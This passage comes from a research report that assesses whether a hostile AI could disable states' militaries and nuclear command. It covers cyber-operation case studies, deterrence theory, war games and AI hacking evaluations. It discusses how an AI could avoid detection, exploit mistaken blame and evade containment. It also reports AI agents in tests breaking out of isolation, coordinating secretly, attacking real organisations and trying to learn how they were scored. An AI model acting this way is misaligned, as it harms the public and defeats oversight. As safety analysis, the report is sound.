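Of the recent cases, the Caracas raid came closest to a complete failure by the defenders to respond. But that failure lasted one night, and the badly prepared military was facing a raid on one compound. The raiders needed only enough confusion to get in and out, whereas an AI trying to hold on to power would need the Venezuelan army to stay passive in the following days as well.

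### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 American bombers attacked three Iranian nuclear sites: Fordo, Isfahan and Natanz, the plant that Stuxnet had damaged years earlier. Cyber Command said on the record only that it had supported the operation. At the time, outside experts could offer little more than hypothetical examples of what the command might have done (DefenseScoop, 2025).

Several unnamed US officials later gave The Record a fuller account, saying that hackers using intelligence from the National Security Agency had attacked a separate military system connected to the nuclear sites, and that this helped prevent Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at the bombers. By targeting one device on a network, such as a router or server, the hackers avoided the harder job of breaking into a system inside one of the fortified sites. If the account is accurate, an attacker may be able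 to disable even a well-protected system, such as an isolated command system, through something less protected that it relies on. One of the officials warned that finding such a point can be "extraordinarily hard" against Iran, China, Russia or North Korea.

The effect did not have to last long, because the Americans hit all three sites in less than half an hour. Nobody has said how long the Iranian system stayed down or how long the hackers had prepared. It is also unclear how much Iran could have fired without the cyberattack, since Israeli and American operations in 2024 and 2025 had already severely degraded its air defences, according to RUSI's *Control, Alt, Influence*. The hackers only cleared the way for the strike. A dozen of the heaviest American bunker-busting bombs damaged the enrichment site, according to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*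 (2025).

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. Two days later Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers", and that their attacks on Iran's communications and sensors had left it unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively". His remarks, which appear in The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, are unusually detailed for an official statement about cyber operations, but they do not separate the effects of hacking from those of satellites, jammers and bombs. The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. These included command centres of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026), so bombs would have damaged Iranian communications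 even without any hacking.

Iran did respond. It retaliated against neighbouring countries in the opening days, according to Breaking Defense's *Here’s how cyber could have been used to target Iran* (2026), and Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury*, a less established source, reports that American air defences intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles. Caine's word "effectively" allows for some response, and Iran might have fired more, or aimed better, with its networks intact. But missile crews who already have their targets and instructions need very little communication to launch. *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* (Lopez, 2026) reports that American forces were still fighting a month after the campaign began.

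Hacking seems to have mattered most in the campaign as a source of intelligence. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the opening strikes. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises what unnamed sources told the Financial Times about the killing. Israel was monitoring nearly all the traffic cameras in Tehran and had deeply penetrated the mobile phone networks, which allowed it to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials at his compound. Another operation disrupted phone service nearby so that his bodyguards could not receive a warning. All this took Israel years of work and also relied on human spies.

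The same Israeli sources said the feeds become less useful once bombs fall, because targets change their routines and move to bunkers. About four hours into the attack, the Iranian government shut off the internet across the country. Uren doubts this was solely a reaction to hacking, since the regime often shuts off the internet, but he suggests that a successful cyber campaign may push its victims into drastic steps that end the campaign's usefulness. Iran still fired missiles after losing its supreme leader and much of its network.

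Shortly after the bombing started, hackers also sent users of a popular prayer app messages urging Iranian soldiers to lay down their weapons or join the "forces of liberation". The messages were the only publicly known attempt in these operations to stop troops from fighting by digital means alone, and there is no public evidence that they persuaded many soldiers.

### Older cases in Syria and North Korea

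On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. Within weeks, the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that Israel had electronically penetrated Syria's air-defence network, and Richard Clarke, a former White House official, later wrote that Syrian operators saw an empty sky on their radar screens. Neither account has official confirmation. Other reports describe ordinary jamming and the bombing of a radar site near the Turkish border, and Syria at first said publicly that its air defences had confronted the aircraft. Whatever method Israel used, it needed to work for only part of one night, and aircraft still had to drop the bombs.

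The North Korean case rests mainly on a New York Times investigation by David Sanger and William Broad, published in March 2017. They reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, in the hope of sabotaging test launches. Many launches then failed, including seven of the eight tests of the medium-range Musudan missile in 2016. The reporters could not establish how many failures, if any, sabotage caused. Sceptics such as the missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis pointed out that new missiles often fail and that North Korea was rapidly testing an unproven design.

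In 2017 North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles with a different engine. If there was sabotage, it delayed the program by perhaps two years, and it worked against engineers running tests, not missile crews ordered to fire in a war.

### Whether cyber means alone stopped anyone

The following table sets the six cases side by side.

| Operation | Target | Preparation | Effect on forces | Duration | Physical force as well? |
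|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | Satellite modems, some in military and police use | Unknown; break-in the evening before | Loss of a backup link; worse at the front, possibly | About two days; weeks for some modems | Yes: invasion and jamming |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Power, radar and radios, according to unnamed officials | Months, by one expert's guess | Late reaction; share due to hacking unknown | One night | Yes: about 150 aircraft |
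| Iran, 2025 | A military system linked to the nuclear sites, according to unnamed officials | Unknown | Helped prevent missile launches at bombers | Unknown; the strikes took under half an hour | Yes: bombers |
| Iran, 2026 | Communications and sensors; phones near the leader's compound, according to unnamed sources | Years, for the Israeli intelligence work | Disrupted, but Iran retaliated | Most useful in the first hours | Yes: over 1,000 targets in a day |
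| Syria, 2007 | Air-defence network, according to press reports | Unknown | Aircraft reached the target | Part of one night | Yes: air strike |
| North Korea, 2014–2017 | Missile tests, according to press reports | Unknown | Perhaps more failed tests | Two years at most | None reported |

Cyber operations alone did not make any force in these cases stop fighting. In the five cases that involved combat, the attacker also used aircraft, missiles or troops, and in the two wars that lasted weeks or longer, the defenders kept fighting throughout. The most effective cyber operations were short and opened a path for a physical attack at a time the attacker chose. A hostile AI with no bombers of its own would be unable to carry out the physical attacks that did most of the damage.

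That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because none of these states had much reason to try hacking alone. RUSI points out that once a military operation is under way, bombing infrastructure gives more certain results than cyber operations usually can. A state with bombers will generally use them, so these cases can't show how much hackers would have achieved as the only weapon, with the whole budget.

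### How far the cases apply to an AI

The attackers probably held back some of their cyber tools. Former officials and cyber operators told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected Cyber Command to save some capabilities for particular moments later in the Iran campaign. RUSI notes that access to an opponent's networks may be more useful for spying after an operation than for the operation itself. Russia maintained or even increased its hacking of other countries while fighting in Ukraine. States hold tools back because they expect other enemies and other wars. An AI attempting a takeover might expect only one chance and use all its tools at once.

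The defenders were also weaker than the states an AI would have to deal with, or at least very different from them. Venezuela had a failing grid and exposed air defences, and Iran had lost much of its air defence before the 2025 raid. Erica Lonergan, a former director of the congressional commission on cyber strategy, told The Record that she would not generalise from these two countries to a conflict with an opponent like China.

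Ukraine's army began the war largely with Soviet-era equipment. Much of it presumably had little or no connectivity, so hackers had less to attack than in a force with modern networked weapons.

The number of skilled people also limited what Russia could do. According to Microsoft figures cited by Bateman, it used four new kinds of destructive software in the first week of the war and introduced none between early April and late June. Its hackers turned to quicker methods and made more mistakes. Capable AI seems more likely to remove this limit than the others. Russia attacked 22 organisations in the first week, and at that rate it would have attacked more than 1,100 in a year.

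More attacks of the same kind might still not have been enough. Microsoft found that the victims of the early wave suffered only limited operational impact, even though the attackers had had time to prepare. To stop an army, an AI would also need better-chosen targets and access to systems that the Russians apparently never reached. In the operations against Iran, as with Stuxnet, someone first had to learn details such as which device mattered to an air-defence system or where Khamenei's guards parked.

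Outside help also mattered a great deal in Ukraine. Bateman attributes part of its resilience to support from some of the world's most capable companies and governments, and its Starlink terminals came from a country that was not under attack. An AI that struck all the major powers at once could leave nobody able to send replacements.

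## War games and deterrence theory on attacked command systems

There is no public record of one nuclear power disabling another's command system during a crisis, so scholars have studied how the victim's leaders might react by reasoning about their incentives and by watching people make decisions in simulated crises. Most of this work is about two hostile states, but it also matters for an AI takeover, because an AI that disabled most of a country's nuclear forces would still have to worry about what the remaining forces might do.

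### Access that nobody can reveal

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue that hacking usually gives states a modest advantage on top of their ordinary military power. They make an exception for hacking an opponent's NC3 during a nuclear crisis, which they think could make war more likely.

The argument starts from the idea that states often fight because they disagree about who would win. If both sides expect the same outcome at the same cost, they can usually find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Nuclear weapons make it easier to agree on the likely outcome because their owners can display them. An enemy who has counted a state's missiles still can't stop all of them, and a single missile that gets through can destroy a capital. The Soviet Union was secretive about most military matters, but it paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of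 foreign attachés.

Access to a computer network is worth much less once the victim knows about it. An attacker who proves that it has broken into a command system also shows the defenders what to repair, and a warning without proof looks like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, because the victim can't credibly promise to leave the flaw alone. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when any warning would have let the United States disperse its fleet. The attacker therefore keeps quiet, and the victim continues to act as if its deterrent works.

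Strategists often describe a nuclear crisis as a game of chicken, in which each side can stand firm or back down, and war follows if both stand firm. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, builds on this game. Suppose, for illustration, that the disputed territory is worth 1 to each state, backing down has a payoff of 0, and a nuclear war has a payoff of -99 for each. Standing firm is then worth the risk only if the chance that the other side stands firm is below 1 in 100.

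Now suppose that one state secretly gains the ability to block most of the other's missiles, so that war would cost it only 4. It will stand firm as long as the chance that the other state also stands firm is below 1 in 5. The other state still believes that its opponent faces a cost of 99 and expects it to back down, so it may well stand firm too. If it does, both states have acted sensibly on what they know, and the result is a war that the victim would have avoided if it had known about its opponent's new ability.

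What happens after an intrusion depends on whether the victim notices it and can repair the damage. The table lists the outcomes that Gartzke and Lindsay expect in a crisis, including cases where the victim wrongly thinks it has found an intrusion.

| What the victim notices | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War, because the victim is overconfident |
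| An intrusion it can't repair | The rival can bluff, or the victim may fire early | The rival can coerce, or the victim may fire early |
| An intrusion it repairs | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

They think the most dangerous pairs combine a strong state with a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state has a good chance of breaking into the weaker one's command system, and the weaker one has little chance of noticing. Two strong states are safer because each can expect the other to catch an intruder.

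The theory only partly fits an AI attacker. An AI that had secretly disabled one state's missiles would have no obvious reason to tell that state's rivals. No government would then become bolder, so the danger of war would begin when someone discovered the sabotage. The AI would also benefit from the victim's false confidence, since a government that trusts its deterrent has no reason to repair it.

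### "Use it or lose it"

A state that sees it is losing its ability to fire nuclear weapons may decide to fire them while it still can, which strategists call "use it or lose it". *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, that the superpowers might come to fear for their command systems so much that they would seriously consider striking first. It also quotes a joint American and Chinese study for the Carnegie Endowment (2021), which concluded that a cyberattack on nuclear command would put the victim under "significant pressure to escalate conflict".

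An attack that works only partly may create the most pressure to launch. An attack that disables everything at once leaves the victim with nothing to fire, and one that nobody notices creates no urgency. But a government that has lost two radars and contact with half its missiles still has the other half, and has good reason to doubt that it will have them tomorrow. It also knows that a nuclear first strike would probably begin with an attack on radars and communications. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the pressure to be especially strong when the victim has discovered only part of the intrusion, and so may be counting on weapons that no longer work.

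However, losing weapons is not by itself a reason to fire them. Suppose leaders expect 100 units of damage if the enemy strikes first, and 80 if they strike first and the enemy hits back with what survives. Striking first reduces their expected damage only if they think an enemy attack is more than 80 percent likely. If their own strike could destroy most of the enemy's weapons and cut the damage to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 percent. States whose rivals have missile submarines at sea are much closer to the first case. That is a good reason to think the fear is exaggerated for the largest nuclear powers, though leaders with a few minutes to decide might not reason this way.

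Leaders who knew they were facing an AI would gain almost nothing by firing at another country, since that would do little to stop it. But the first signs would be failing radars and communication links, and the obvious suspect would be another nuclear state. An AI that attacked all nine nuclear states at once would probably succeed only partly against some of them. Those governments would have working weapons and failing systems, and they might blame the wrong attacker. Some states have also arranged for their forces to act without headquarters, which would add to the danger.

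Gartzke and Lindsay also give a reason to doubt that hacking alone would be enough. They describe CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War programme known from documents obtained by an East German intelligence officer. It supposedly included blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. They doubt that anyone seriously planned to do this without also destroying the Soviet weapons, because a blinded enemy "would eventually see again" and rush to restore its ability to launch. An AI that could disable networks but not destroy missiles would face this problem with every nuclear state it attacked.

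### Why doubt might lead to caution

Gartzke and Lindsay accept that noticing an attack could also make the victim more willing to compromise. A government that learns its missiles may not work realizes it is weaker than it thought, and it has less reason to start a nuclear war.

Other researchers worry more about overconfidence than fear. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments in which people overestimated cyber capabilities and underestimated their own side's weaknesses. On this view, the danger comes from the attacker, which may be tempted into a wider war because it trusts its cyber weapon too much.

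### A game with 580 players

Schneider and colleagues ran a war game over two years at universities, military colleges and a national laboratory to test whether fear, caution or overconfidence would prevail. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country whose nuclear-armed neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams chose from sixteen actions and wrote a plan, and players explained their reasoning in surveys.

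The researchers randomly assigned teams to have an exploit that could break into the neighbour's NC3, to learn that the neighbour had one against them, or to have both or neither. The descriptions of the two exploits were almost identical. Each would probably work and would stop the other side from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Schneider and colleagues say that such a powerful tool is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised command system with very few backups. They chose this worst case because, if players ignored it, the researchers could conclude that weaker tools wouldn't matter either.

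| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Had none |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Had none |

These results count against "use it or lose it". Teams that were vulnerable and had no exploit never used nuclear weapons, and no team wrote in its plan that fear of the vulnerability was a reason to use them. In the vulnerability-only condition, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they weren't sure their own weapons would work.

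The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included hacking its command system. Nineteen of the 39 combined the hacking with other attacks, such as air strikes. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, although nothing in their briefing suggested they had one. Many players thought hacking nuclear command was less provocative than the alternatives because it was covert. If real leaders think this way, states might well hack each other's nuclear command systems in a crisis, and an AI's intrusion would be easy to mistake for a rival state's.

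Worryingly, some vulnerable teams responded to the threat with pre-delegation, giving lower-ranking commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons, and some wanted to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this policy. Schneider and colleagues found these choices in the written plans and do not say how many teams made them. A state that adopted such a policy would be harder to neutralise by cutting off its leaders, and more likely to launch by accident.

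If the teams were split evenly, each condition had about 29, so 21 percent is about six teams and 11 percent is about three. That difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is harder to attribute to chance, since no team without one used nuclear weapons.

The game also left out the situation that worries "use it or lose it" theorists most. Players learned that an enemy could attack their command system, but the enemy never did, so no team had to decide what to do while its radars were failing and some of its missiles had stopped responding. The imagined exploit would also have cut off all the victim's weapons, whereas a real attack would probably leave some working.

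### Rogue AI agents in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which the attacker is an AI. Across the four runs, the participants were 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the President on national security.

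In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

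The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they would have treated the attack as an act of war and responded assertively, for instance by mobilising to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both. An AI might therefore delay an effective response by leaving governments unsure whom to fight, which would be much easier than breaking into their nuclear command systems.

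Some measures made sense to the players whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They were less sure that the government could carry them out. They lacked:

- a quick way to establish who was behind an AI-enabled attack, and experts who could analyse the AI itself;
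- a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, and a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything;
- a means of counterattacking the AI, for which their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons;
- backup systems for finance, food and health care;
- a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI.

In one of the four runs, players also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need a trusted way to talk to companies and allies. The thin line carries short orders to nuclear forces, so it would not meet this need. The President might still be able to order a missile launch but have no reliable way to ask a cloud company to turn off its servers.

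Many players thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible in the second half of the game. RAND had written the AI's success into the scenario, so their view is not evidence that an AI could spread so far. The players' complaints about the government's limited ability to shut systems down or attribute an attack are more useful, because they were about existing tools.

RAND's series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise, which Girven mentions alongside Robot Insurgency in a newsletter on the geopolitics of advanced AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. Repeating the method with different people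 and scripts should help separate the players' own judgments from reactions to a particular scenario.

### What role-play can establish

Players know that nobody will die, and most of them have never held the office they are playing. In the Schneider game, 16 percent of the players had nuclear expertise and 18 percent were students or in entry-level jobs. Schneider and colleagues argue that several hours of group discussion still resemble a real crisis more closely than a survey does. Players may be bolder than a president because the stakes are imaginary, or more restrained because colleagues are watching, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

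Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves, because all the teams shared the same artificial setting and the differences between them probably reflect what they were told. The 21 percent figure does not mean that a government with an exploit has a one in five chance of starting a nuclear war. RAND's exercises had no comparison group. Smith and colleagues present them as a way to find out which questions and tools matter, not to predict what a government would do.

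Neither kind of exercise can show whether the attack is technically feasible, because the organisers decide that in advance. The Schneider game assumed that an exploit existed, and Robot Insurgency assumed that AI agents had already escaped control and spread.

Researchers have also started using AI models as players, which makes it easy to run a scenario thousands of times. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put questions about nuclear policy to eight language models, asking each question five times. In escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. A model that changes its advice when asked again is a poor stand-in for any particular leader, although researchers cannot test a real leader's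 consistency in the same way.

In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026, members of two congressional committees played Washington against an AI agent representing Beijing. The organisers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An agent trained this way can't draw on secret plans or undiscovered operations.

### Proposed limits around nuclear command

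In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for limiting these dangers. Both take part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit bans on an AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

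The proposals address mistaken blame. If an AI system malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions and attacked a rival's nuclear command, the rival might have only minutes to decide whether the attack had been ordered. The government operating the AI could use the hotline to say that the attack was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. Participants in Robot Insurgency asked for much the same thing.

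Limits on autonomous attacks would do less about the danger that Gartzke and Lindsay describe, because a government could still break into a rival's command system if a person gave the order, and the victim would be just as overconfident. Gartzke and Lindsay also doubt that a complete ban would work, because inspectors can't easily monitor a technology that depends on deception. Most teams with an exploit in the war game used it once the crisis became serious, which is another reason to doubt a ban. Schneider and colleagues recommend building command systems with more separate paths and fewer central hubs, so that an attacker can't be confident of success. That would also help against an AI, which a treaty would not bind.

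A definition of human control would also have to cover more than the final decision to launch. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, notes that a state could honour this and still use AI to process early-warning data, for example. Jiang says in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that researchers need to study actual military uses of AI to work out what meaningful control would look like in practice.

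Neither government had publicly endorsed the September proposals when they appeared, but both had shown some interest in the subject. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments. That month CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also urged President Trump to reaffirm human control and let specialists from both sides discuss AI in nuclear operations.

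The hotline may be the most useful of the proposals against a rogue AI, but in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have chosen a response, which may take days. For a hotline to help leaders who have only minutes, both governments would have to decide beforehand what their duty officers may say on it.

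## What tests of AI hacking ability cover and leave out

The war games started from the assumption that an attacker could get into a command system. Tests of AI hacking ability help show whether an AI could do this. No government has published results from an AI attacking a military command system, so the evidence comes from simulated company networks, short puzzles, commercial products and a few incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations. This evidence also goes out of date quickly. Results from spring 2026 understated what the best models could do by the end of the year.

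### Simulated networks

The most detailed results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their release. It builds cyber ranges in which a model must carry out an entire attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

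In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete The Last Ones. It got through 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, AISI found. No model finished Cooling Tower until AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Both ranges are easy targets in some respects, because the model starts with access to the network and nobody defends it. AISI adds in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* that models are not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts.

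AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers planted no weakness for the model to find. The network has three separately administered parts, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Two OpenAI models reached that goal in every attempt, AISI announced on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

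| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
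| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts per model, small differences mean little. For example, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones twice, a figure from an earlier AISI report. The Zero Energy results, however, are too lopsided to be due to chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The figure of just over five hours in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) is for the fastest run only. The models had to do original research, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which AISI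 had not seen in its earlier ranges.

AISI's test was easier than intended because an error in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and no human or AI security team was there to respond. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

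OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also turned off. That matters when judging what a criminal could do with the public version, but much less when judging the risk of a takeover, since a hostile AI would not rely on a company's permission to hack.

### Shorter tasks and the rate of improvement

AISI also gives models a set of shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a single program, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

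In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Software engineering results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of about four months.

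These estimates have become hard to make because the tasks are now too easy for the models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task so that it can compare models over time, and says that without the limit the success rates would be too high to measure. The trend therefore probably underestimates what models can do on tasks of this kind, but it provides very little evidence about how they would perform in an operation that takes months.

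*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compared AI agents with people on the same hacking puzzles. The people ranged from novices to technical users with some security background. They had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but almost never solved the harder puzzles. In 2026 the researchers gave the puzzles to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

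That study shows that AI has overtaken amateurs, but it included no professional attackers of the kind a state employs. Its puzzles were also passive. Sperisen and colleagues think such tests may be close to saturation, and they want future ones to include defenders who can detect an attack and fight back.

The company Irregular, working with OpenAI, used real products instead of puzzles. Its main test gives a model a goal and current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

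GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on Irregular's evasion tasks, against 51 percent for its predecessor. The evasion score may be the most important number in the assessment for an attacker trying to neutralise a state, because such an attacker must avoid early detection.

### OpenAI's Critical level

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

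Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes High, the level below Critical, as already covering a model that can remotely attack well-defended systems through unknown flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in February, so OpenAI's models took about seven months to move from High to Critical.

Public test results fit the second way of qualifying better than the first. In Zero Energy, the Astra models received only an objective and devised new techniques to reach it. Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets counts against the first way, though OpenAI may have other, unpublished evidence. A company may also classify a model cautiously because it can't rule out a capability. A "hardened" target in such a policy might be a carefully maintained commercial server, which is very different from a submarine's radio receiver.

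### Agents that left the test

Some AI agents have attacked real organisations during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

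Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that testers had set up wrongly. In an incident at AISI, some agents took sustained action against real people after the institute gave them internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

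These incidents are better evidence than the ranges that hundreds of agents can coordinate without anyone telling them to. An attack on many headquarters at once would require such coordination. The incidents are also better evidence about containment, because people who thought they had contained the agents were wrong. Military air gaps also depend on people setting them up correctly, though militaries have had far longer to practise than AI companies. But the organisations the agents reached were connected to the internet, and there is no public evidence that the agents got into a classified network.

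Criminals are also using agents. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and AI changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks. In November an attack disrupted some online services of Britain's welfare department, but pension and benefit payments continued as normal. The prime minister said the attack appeared to involve AI.

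### How a military target differs

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that AISI ran the Zero Energy simulation with the internet off. This is less like an air gap than it sounds, because although the models could not look anything up, they had a working connection to a machine on the simulated network from the start. None of these tests requires a model to start outside an air gap and find a way in.

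**Known software.** The tests use fairly realistic software. Zero Energy ran Windows, and Irregular used current commercial products. Military networks also run a lot of commercial software, and every publicly known tool for crossing air gaps targeted Windows computers. AISI thinks Zero Energy is unlike most companies because all its computers are on site and it uses no cloud services. That makes it more like a classified network, whose administrators cannot easily move everything to an outside provider.

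AISI's ranges have no active defenders, but *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 20 runs. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, and the defender had 30 minutes to prepare. On a company network with few internal barriers, the attackers won all ten runs. In eight of them, they took over the defender's own monitoring tool and used it to control other machines. On the second network, which strictly separated its sections, the defenders won or drew all ten.

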